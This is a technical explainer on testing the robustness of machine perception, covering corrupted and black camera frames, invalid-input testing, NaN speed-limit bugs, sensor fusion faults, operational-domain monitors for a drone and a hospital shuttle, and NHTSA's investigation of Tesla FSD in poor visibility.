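Interactions between perturbations are not always harmful. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) ran a pilot experiment on one model that reads and reasons about text in images, using one dataset and one severity level. Combinations of three perturbations generally did about as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, or less. Pixelation with snow produced the lowest accuracy.

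The number of scenarios grows quickly when factors are tested in combination. One more weather setting with three levels would turn the 972 scenarios into 2,916, and Vassilev and colleagues say this growth kept them from testing more factors or finer steps.

### What larger models have changed

Newer detectors often build on large vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Open-vocabulary detectors, for example, look for whatever objects a written prompt names. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of these detectors on pixelated COCO images. The largest YOLO-World model kept 27% of the accuracy it had on the original images, while the largest GLEE model kept 84%.

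The difference came mainly from the vision backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Detectors with similar backbones lost similar amounts of performance, even when their other parts differed. Language didn't help much once the visual features had deteriorated, and the amount of training data was only weakly related to robustness.

Robustness also depended on the images. Performance fell most for small objects and crowded scenes, and models appeared nearly twice as robust on one collection of mostly large, isolated objects as they did on COCO. A shuttle maker who tests on people standing close to the camera would similarly overestimate robustness. Pathak and colleagues found that overlap between objects hardly affected robustness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ambulance result, because they measured the additional loss from pixelation, which can be small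 even for an object that is hard to find in the original image.

General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can lose more accuracy to mild image corruption than to severe corruption. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open models under 133 settings. On a benchmark of everyday visual questions, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the accuracy of the nine main models by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points, and sometimes did more damage than stronger blur of the same type. Testers who assume that a model passing at high severity will also pass at low severity would therefore miss some failures. Resampling and elastic distortion lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

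Turning images upside down lowered the models' scores by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of these losses may not come from model errors, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, even for questions about colour.

Measuring accuracy alone can also miss damage. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found across 13 models that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right, which matters for any system that uses a confidence threshold.

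In *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,102 questions about distances, directions and sizes in indoor scenes. They showed each scene clean and with nine simulated degradations, including haze, low light and motion blur.

| | Score on clean images | Average score on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.1 | 56.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 44.2 |
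| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, retrained on degraded images | 73.2 | 66.1 |

Degrading the images lowered people's scores far more than the models', and Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored people in haze, motion blur and over-exposure. The models lost less partly because they started with lower scores and had less room to fall, since GPT-5.4 scored 35.1 without seeing any image. Retraining raised both the clean and degraded scores by 24 points, so the loss from degradation stayed at about 7 points. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless present the retraining as a large gain in robustness.

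Stronger models have appeared since, and they still make visual errors on undegraded images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate its chance of getting 16 correct answers in a row on a family, four for each variant. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

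The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would be right 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it usually got wrong. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had errors on just one of their four variants. A model could answer three versions of a question perfectly and fail on a fourth that differed only in layout or names.

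Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted. Another AI model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

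Every original question had already made at least one of five earlier models fail, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. People also made mistakes, individually answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least three out of four people solved.

Software that combines frames can compensate if the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, but it can't recover someone the detector misses in every frame. In Kelly and colleagues' test, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts.

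## What happens when the input is invalid?

Conventional software often crashes on invalid input, and the Ballista project measured how often. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, tested 233 functions that operating systems offer to other programs, such as reading from a file. On the ten systems they tried, 42% to 63% of the functions had robustness problems, and 10% to 23% of the tests ended in a crash or a hang. Ballista eventually covered 30 systems, including Windows 95 to XP. According to Hutchison and colleagues, most of them failed more than 10% of the tests, and 57 functions could crash the whole operating system after a single invalid call. Testers chose these inputs to cause failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

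Ballista takes its inputs from a dictionary, a short list of troublesome values for each data type. For integers, the list includes 0, −1 and the largest integer the computer can store. For files, it includes a file that the test has already deleted. Because the values are chosen by data type rather than by function, 190 of them were enough to test all 233 functions.

Random input is much less efficient than a dictionary of test values. Suppose a function fails only on the largest 32-bit integer. A random 32-bit number has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure, while a dictionary of 20 integers that includes the largest one will trigger it within 20 attempts. If the function takes three integers, trying every combination of dictionary values takes 8,000 tests. Dictionaries also work across different systems, presumably because different programmers forget the same cases. One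 or two bad values are usually enough to cause a failure.

Ballista's dictionary of test values needs ordinary values too, because one bad value can hide the failure that another would cause. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes returned normally whatever the other inputs were, so a missing data buffer caused a crash only when Ballista combined it with a valid length.

A dictionary can still miss faults its makers didn't think of. In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy compared flipped bits, data-type errors and random values at the boundary between an operating system and its device drivers. They report that the choice among these affects both how precise the evaluation is and how much work it takes, so failure rates from different kinds of bad input aren't directly comparable.

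### Altering a robot's messages while it runs

A robot runs many programs that send each other messages about speed, position or obstacles. Feeding a bad value to one program in isolation often achieves little, because the robot first has to start up and then needs constant feedback from its own movements. Hutchison and colleagues therefore built ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), which intercepts messages inside a running system. A test might replace the speed in every message from the wheel sensor between seconds 12 and 15 and leave everything else unchanged, so the robot keeps driving.

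ASTAA checks for crashes, hangs and violations of safety rules, such as a robot moving while its emergency stop is engaged. Over five years, the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles. They then analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects.

A single bad value in one field of one message could trigger 42% of these bugs. Many also required 10 to 14 fields to meet particular conditions. The robot's normal operation met those conditions, but a tester who wrote messages from scratch would rarely have hit the right combination.

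About 69% of the bugs were crashes or hangs. The share is probably lower for robots in general, because some of the tested systems had no written safety rules, so ASTAA could check for little else. In one system with such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or hang. These bugs are more dangerous, because a vehicle that ignores its speed limit keeps moving, whereas it may stop if its software crashes.

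Simple input checks would have prevented most of the bugs. Hutchison and colleagues classified 58 as preventable by checking one value at a time, for example against a permitted range, and 40 by checking whether values agree with each other, such as whether the stated size of a grid equals its width times its height. Only 14 of the classified bugs would have got past both kinds of check. Most of the systems were prototypes, so finished products may have fewer such bugs.

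Developers don't always believe such findings. ASTAA found that one robot arm accepted negative angles without limit and could hit its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, then triggered the bug by accident a few weeks later and badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

### The speed limit that never applied

"Not a number", or NaN, is a special value that computers return when a calculation such as 0/0 has no meaningful result. Checking whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to something always returns "false". One of the robots compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN, the comparison returned false, so the software never detected that the robot was too fast, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

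Here are two ways to program the shuttle's limit of 20 km/h:

| Measured speed | "Brake if speed > 20" | "Brake unless speed ≤ 20" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Drives on | Drives on |
| 25 | Brakes | Brakes |
| NaN | Drives on | Brakes |
| −25 (in reverse) | Drives on | Drives on |

The two rules agree on every ordinary number, so testing with valid speeds cannot reveal the difference between them. The last row also corresponds to a real bug. ASTAA found a vehicle that exceeded its speed limit in reverse because the software compared the negative speed with a positive limit. "Brake unless −20 ≤ speed ≤ 20" handles all four rows correctly.

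NaN also spreads, because any arithmetic with it gives NaN. If the shuttle smooths its speed by adding 90% of the previous value to 10% of the new reading, one NaN reading makes every later value NaN.

The same thing can happen in the pedestrian detector. Suppose the software prepares each image by subtracting its average brightness and dividing by the spread of its pixel values. A completely black frame has no spread, so every pixel becomes 0/0. If the confidence scores are then NaN, none of them exceeds the threshold of 0.50, and the detector returns an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty road.

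### An ordinary answer to a black image

On Ballista's failure scale, a failure is "silent" when the software should have reported an error but returned as if nothing were wrong. Kropp and colleagues could not detect such failures, because doing so required detailed information about every function. Silent failure is the normal case for a learned model. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on any grid of numbers, whether it shows a street, a test pattern or nothing. A detector should respond to a black frame with an error message, but it cannot do so if it can only return boxes, labels and scores.

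Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this on vision-language models. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes and 15 kinds of image corruption, including crashed cameras, lost frames and bit errors. They also replaced the images with completely black ones. These are the results for multiple-choice questions about what a road user is doing, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%:

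| Model | Correct with clean images | Correct with black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o's unchanged score is not evidence of robustness. A model can often guess the answer from the camera and object position given in the question, and most road users are going straight ahead anyway. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers to make guessing harder, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every corruption. If a score is the same without images, the images contributed little to it, and the test can't measure robustness to damaged ones. Black images are therefore an easy control to add to any robustness test of this kind.

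The models at the bottom of the table may have behaved better than those at the top. Their scores below 33% suggest that they sometimes declined to choose an answer, as a vehicle would need them to, but accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A further experiment supports this reading. When the question mentioned a crashed camera, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, and some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer from the image. Without such a hint, they rarely mentioned the damage.

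These models are old by now, but the newer GPT-5.4 also reached much of its SpaceDG score without seeing any image.

### Frozen frames

A black frame is at least easy to recognise. A frozen one shows a perfectly good picture of the past. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, compared the two on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each arm had one camera overlooking the scene and one on its wrist. The table shows what happened in simulation when the scene camera failed at the start of a task, for a model called π0.5:

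| Share of attempts | Normal | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 23.3% | 2.7% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 85.3% |
| The arm moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 14.0% | 39.3% |
| Contact force stayed above 100 N for at least five steps | 0% | 1.3% | 36.7% |

When the wrist image was frozen, the arm's commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, they were essentially unrelated to the normal commands. A likely reason is that the frozen image is correct when it freezes and becomes misleading only as the arm moves. Comparing the commands with normal ones would therefore not reveal the fault at first.

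Black images aren't always safer than frozen ones. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in six of 150 attempts (4.0%) with a black image and three of 150 (2.0%) with a frozen one, which is too few drops to show a difference. But a version of the model without information about its own joint positions dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts after a blackout.

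In ten trials per condition on a real arm, π0.5 completed the task nine times when the scene camera's image was black, five times when it was frozen, and never when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something other than the target. Frozen images had consistently brought the simulated arm closer to its joint limits, but they did not do so consistently on the real arm.

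Software that can identify a bad frame need not pass it to the model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, marked lost cameras as missing and trained models on examples with that mark. Combined with short-term predictions of the missing view, this recovered part of the lost performance in simulated kitchens. For one of the two models, the method also beat the same amount of extra training without missing cameras, so extra training alone did not explain that model's gain.

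### Dropped and misaligned data

Combining a camera with LiDAR should help when one of them fails, but it depends on how much the model uses each. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports these average precision scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reward finding objects without adding false ones:

| Detector | Clean | Half the camera frames stuck | Half the LiDAR frames stuck | No LiDAR points |
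|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 0 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 65.9 | 33.4 | 0 |

Camera faults appear to have almost no effect on TransFusion. The benchmark paper's explanation, which also applies to GPT-4o's score on black images, is that the camera contributed little even when it worked. Without LiDAR points, neither detector found anything, even though the camera images were still good. These detectors are from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of the camera.

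Data from different sensors can also be out of sync. Suppose the shuttle's LiDAR data are 0.3 seconds older than its camera image. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m per second moves 45 cm in that time, about the width of her body, so her LiDAR points land on the wall beside her in the image. Software that pairs the two data streams often accepts any pair whose timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how this check can accept a mismatched pair, which can lead to ghost objects or missed detections.

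A knock to the camera has a similar effect. If it turns the camera by 2 degrees, the two sensors disagree by 35 cm at 10 m and by 1.7 m at 50 m. Random rotations of up to 5 degrees, together with small shifts, lowered MVX-Net's score from 61.0 to 50.8.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 routines for damaging camera, LiDAR and radar data, with four levels of severity, so testers no longer have to program all these faults themselves. The routines cover hardware, weather, calibration and software faults, and combinations such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. The toolkit labels every damaged frame, so testers can use it to test whether a check detects the fault.

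A crash that follows an injected fault may have another cause. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran scenarios with and without the fault to identify the violations it caused. They tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulation and then used a real vehicle to reproduce more than 60% of the violations they had found.

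### Which faults do simple checks catch?

Many of these faults are easy to detect without any understanding of the scene:

| Fault | Simple check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No frame arrives | Time since the last frame | Gaps shorter than the limit |
| Incomplete or scrambled frame | Size and checksum (a number computed from the data, which changes if the data change) | Damage from before the camera computed the checksum |
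| NaN or impossible value | Range check that NaN fails | Wrong values within the range |
| Black frame | Minimum brightness and contrast | A frame that is black only where the pedestrian stands |
| Frozen frame | Age of the timestamp, comparison with the previous frame | An old picture with a new timestamp and slightly different pixels |
| Frames in the wrong order | Sequence numbers | Numbers that the software assigns after the mix-up |
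| Camera and LiDAR out of step | Difference between timestamps | Differences within the tolerance, or a wrong clock |
| Camera knocked out of position | None that looks at one frame alone | Everything, unless software compares the camera with another sensor or a map |

The checks near the top of the table need only the data themselves. Further down, each frame can be valid by itself but inconsistent with the previous frame, the clock or another sensor. ASTAA's bugs show the same division between checks on single values and checks for consistency.

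Comparing pixels as well as timestamps helps detect a frozen frame, because driver software may put a new timestamp on an old image. Camera noise makes successive frames differ slightly even when the shuttle is stationary, so two identical frames are suspicious. The comparison fails if other software recompresses each copy and changes a few pixels.

Every check also needs a limit, and a strict limit causes false alarms. Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and loses 1% of them at random. If the shuttle brakes after one missing frame, it brakes about every 10 seconds. If it waits for three in a row, it brakes about once in 28 hours of driving, but at 20 km/h it travels 1.7 m in those 0.3 seconds. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a cable is loose, so false alarms could be much more frequent. Possenti and colleagues let testers schedule faults in bursts, so a team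 can try different limits before choosing one.

When the sun is low and straight ahead, or fog limits visibility to 90 m, the shuttle should not be driving. Images from a working camera still pass every check in the table, because the data are valid.

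## What should a system do outside its domain, and can that be tested?

The shuttle's maker has promised no particular recall in fog with 90 m visibility, so a test there has no required recall to check against. Measuring recall can still be useful because it shows how abruptly the detector fails. But the hospital needs the shuttle to recognise the situation and respond safely by warning somebody, slowing down, stopping or handing over control.

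If a pedestrian is ahead and the shuttle is outside its domain, there are four possible outcomes:

| Detector | Does the shuttle recognise that it is outside? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds her | Yes | It stops, although it could have driven on safely |
| Finds her | No | It brakes for her as usual |
| Misses her | Yes | It stops because of the fog, and she is safe if it stops in time |
| Misses her | No | It drives towards her |

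Recall treats both misses alike, although only one of them leaves the shuttle driving towards a person.

A detector that also works well outside its domain is useful. If the developers trained it on many night scenes, it may still detect people under street lamps while the shuttle returns to its depot after sunset. The maker shouldn't rely on this without testing the detector as thoroughly at night as by day. After those tests, the maker could add night to the domain.

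The dangerous outcome is a confident error, because nothing in the output indicates the mistake. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box and therefore no confidence score.

The safe response depends on the machine and on what has gone wrong. The shuttle needs about 10.5 m to stop from 20 km/h but only 3.3 m from 10 km/h. Slowing down therefore helps in fog, where the detector may still find people nearby, but not if mud covers the lens. Stopping is usually safe for a shuttle, except perhaps where it would block the ambulance entrance.

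Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, consider what an air taxi could do if its software wrongly reports a person on the landing pad. It could fly to another site, ask a remote pilot for help, or hover and check again later. They point out that even a false report becomes dangerous once such options run out.

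Testers can check the response to any condition they can produce or simulate. The shuttle should start inside its domain and cross the limit while driving, because a shuttle that refuses to leave the depot in fog may still fail to react to fog it drives into. Suppose steam from the hospital laundry drifts across the path and cuts visibility to 30 m, while a gauge on the roof still measures 2 km. If the shuttle takes two seconds to recognise the steam, it travels 11 m before it starts to brake and another 10.5 m while stopping. That total of 21.5 m is too long if a pedestrian is 15 m ahead, even though stopping was the correct response. The test therefore has to measure how quickly and within what distance the shuttle stops, as well as whether it stops. Testers also need runs just inside the limit, because a shuttle that never moves would pass every test outside it.

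### Two kinds of monitor

A monitor checks during operation whether the system can handle the current conditions or inputs. One kind compares measured conditions with the written domain. For the shuttle, it would need a light sensor, a visibility gauge, a rain gauge, a speedometer and a few rules such as "visibility ≥ 200 m". The other kind, an out-of-distribution detector, measures how far the input lies from the training data. EASA's Concept Paper calls for checks on inputs "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", which requires both kinds of monitor.

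Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built both for a detector that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. They gave the detector a smaller domain than the aircraft:

| Parameter | Aircraft | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |
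| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

The detector's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. People cover fewer pixels when the camera is higher, speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes a person's outline.

Satellite navigation doesn't give height above the ground directly, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height, which it takes from a map. It checks location as a substitute for image complexity, which is harder to measure. The background is fairly uniform over the airfield, but trees, cars and houses beyond it would make the images more complex.

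The image monitor calculates brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, the same four properties that Dario and colleagues used for runway images. Entropy serves as a rough measure of contrast:

entropy = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here *p(i)* is the share of pixels at brightness level *i*. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, a half-black, half-white image has 1, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. To measure edges, the monitor applies a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness, then computes the share of pixels where the response is strong.

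The monitor compares each property with its distribution in the training images and can reject an image if any value is too extreme. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of good images, together they can reject up to 4%.

Separate checks also miss odd combinations. Suppose entropy and edges usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with high entropy and few edges is then unusual, even if neither value is unusual alone. Torens and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account. For two properties, its square is

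distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where *x* and *y* are the deviations from the average, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation. If both values are 1.5 above average, the distance is 1.5. If entropy is 1.5 above and edges are 1.5 below, it is 6.7. The engineers still have to choose a cut-off. A stricter one rejects more bad images but also makes the detector unavailable more often.

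The two kinds of monitor miss different problems. A visibility gauge can't detect a smear on the lens. An image monitor may detect the smear, but if the developers trained the detector on fog, foggy images resemble the training data and may not trigger an alarm at 90 m visibility. A monitor that checks properties of the whole image can also miss local problems, since a patch of glare just large enough to cover a pedestrian may hardly change those properties.

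The rule for switching back after an alarm also matters. If visibility hovers around 200 m, a shuttle with a single limit at 200 m might stop and start every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. To avoid this, it could stop below 200 m and restart only above 250 m. Torens and colleagues also suggest warning levels before the limit, which would give a pilot more time to act.

### Flight tests of a domain monitor

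In October 2022, the team tested its monitors with a six-rotor drone at the airport in Cochstedt, Germany. Mannequins took the place of people. The detector was a small version of YOLO, trained on public aerial photographs and images from earlier flights. All 12 flights used the same waypoints, but six deliberately broke the detector's limits:

| Flights | Planned conditions | Within the detector's limits? |
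|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 20 to 40 m high, 5 m/s, camera pointing straight down | Yes |
| 4 | 20 m, 15 m/s | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m, 5 m/s | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m, 5 m/s | No, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m, 5 m/s, camera tilted by 45° | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m, 15 m/s | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m, 5 m/s, three layers of transparent tape on the lens | Yes |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random, labelled the 684 objects in them by hand, and calculated recall and precision (the share of detections that are correct):

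| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the detector's limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector performed even worse outside its limits than the figures for all images indicate, because those figures include images within the limits. If half of the mannequins were in images within the limits, recall outside the limits was 0.15.

Filtering out images doesn't improve the detector. It still missed 13% of the mannequins within its limits, and Torens and colleagues regard missing a person during an automated landing as immediately unsafe. The detector can process up to 15 images per second, which gives it more chances to detect someone it misses only briefly.

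The results also don't show that the limits are in the right places. The team planned no flights between 40 and 80 m, so a height limit of 70 m might have separated good images from bad ones just as well as 50 m.

Flight 12 shows why the image monitor is useful. Tape on the lens doesn't affect height, speed, angle or place, so the parameter monitor couldn't detect it. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the other flights, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups.

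The result is clear, but it covers only one strong blur at one airfield. A single layer of tape or a sharp image of a featureless landing pad might give values in between. Torens and colleagues conclude only that detecting blur this way might be feasible.

In their design, a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds help the pilot decide whether to abort. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights tested recognition but not an automatic response.

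### How many alarms are real?

Torens and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and it is hard to judge whether a monitor is usable without one. Suppose 1% of the shuttle's frames come from outside its domain, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of these and on 2% of the frames from inside. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false.

Out of 100,000 frames, 1,000 come from outside, of which the monitor detects 950 and misses 50. The other 99,000 produce 1,980 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

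950 / (950 + 1,980) = 32%

About one alarm in three is real, and one frame in 2,000 is an undetected excursion from the domain. Both figures depend heavily on how often the shuttle leaves its domain:

| Frames from outside | Real alarms per 100,000 frames | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% | 5 |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% | 50 |
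| 20% | 19,000 | 1,600 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% | 2,500 |

The monitor is equally good in every row. A tester who uses equal numbers of frames from inside and outside the domain gets the result in the bottom row, and could wrongly conclude that nearly every alarm in service will be real.

If the shuttle processes ten frames per second and 1% of them fall outside its domain, it gets a false alarm about every five seconds. The engineers could make it wait for three alarms in a row before stopping. If the monitor's errors were independent, the shuttle would stop falsely about once every three and a half hours, and most real alarms would come a few tenths of a second later.

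But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because successive frames look alike. A monitor that misses one frame of laundry steam will probably miss the next one too. Suppose the shuttle drives for ten hours a day and leaves its domain 12 times, for 30 seconds each, which is 1% of the time. If the monitor misses 5% of the frames at random, it will almost certainly detect every excursion within a second. If it instead misses 5% of the excursions entirely, it will miss about three every five days. The detection rate per frame is 95% in both cases, so testers should also report how many complete excursions the monitor missed and how long it took to detect the others.

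### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a monitor of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road and other road users, and needs a human driver to supervise it. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" that is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

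NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis, and extended it from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles. The new notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the suspected defect more specifically as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

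The notice lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert is of little use when the driver is the fallback. At 100 km/h, a car travels 83 m in three seconds, so a driver who takes that long to look up and start braking needs the alert at least 83 m plus the braking distance before the hazard.

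Tesla started developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. In April 2025, Tesla stated publicly that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem with glare.

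In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what a good test of a monitor would measure. Tesla has to state which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first appears, to issue an alert after detection, and to disengage after the alert. For two versions of the detection software, it asks for counts of true and false positives and negatives.

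In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and how much these changes increased missed detections. It asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requests the background to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

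Tesla's public statements make FSD's limits harder for a driver to judge. NHTSA asks the company to explain several of them, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over in a snowstorm before the system issues an alert.

The nine crashes can't establish the monitor's error rate, because they leave out the drives on which an alert came in time. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It has raised concerns about a defect but has not yet established one, and is examining six more incidents that may be related.

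Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false positives. By early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

### When the written domain leaves out what matters

A monitor can correctly check every parameter in the written domain and still miss a condition that affects the model's performance, such as the low sun on a wet road in the shuttle's case.

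Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP computer safety conference, that this problem is fundamental. Engineers can design a physical component for a temperature range and use a thermometer to check that it stays within that range. A human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the same way as the designers and can act when something is wrong. A learned model lacks this understanding because it processes arrays of numbers, while people describe its domain in terms such as weather and road layout. The conditions in which the model actually works may therefore differ from the written ones, and tests based only on the written ones will create false confidence.

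One of their examples is a photograph of street art on a building, which a YOLO detector labelled as a bus. Another is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test vehicle repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. These examples show that models can fail on scenes that people find easy. They give weaker support to the claim that a better domain description wouldn't help, since one that explicitly included people pushing bicycles might have prompted more tests with them.

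Ryan and McDermid propose examining the model to find its actual domain, comparing this with the written domain, and dealing with the gaps. They would retrain the model only if a gap is serious and no other measure deals with it more effectively. For example, if the shuttle's detector missed people in front of a striped fence, the maker could move the route away from the fence.

This approach could reveal conditions that nobody thought to write down, but engineers would have to translate them into something people can recognise or sensors can measure. A condition such as "in front of a striped fence" is usable, but a pattern among hundreds of values inside the network may not be. Ryan and McDermid consider this translation a substantial challenge and are unsure how feasible their proposal is. Retraining can also change the model's actual domain, so engineers might have to repeat the analysis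 after every update.

A more developed proposal, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), starts from records of operation. It represents each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate per parameter, to capture dependencies between parameters that experts find hard to specify in advance.

The shuttle's rule of slowing to 10 km/h below 300 m visibility is such a dependency. Neither a table of separate ranges nor the smallest convex shape around the recorded points captures it. The convex shape wrongly includes 15 km/h at 250 m, which is halfway between 10 km/h at 200 m and 20 km/h at 300 m.

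Christensen and colleagues avoid this by surrounding each recorded point with a bell-shaped function. Its value *a* is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the values from all *n* points into one affinity:

affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

A new condition is inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and only two recorded points are close enough to matter. If they contribute 0.61 and 0.14, the affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86 = 0.66, so the condition is inside. A condition far from every recorded point has an affinity close to zero.

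The method uses held-out recorded points to set the threshold, based on how many valid conditions the engineers are willing to exclude by mistake. If a condition marked by people as outside the domain still gets too high an affinity, the method repeatedly narrows the bell-shaped function that contributes most to it. The same data in any order always produce the same domain, which is useful for certification. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic examples and an aviation case.

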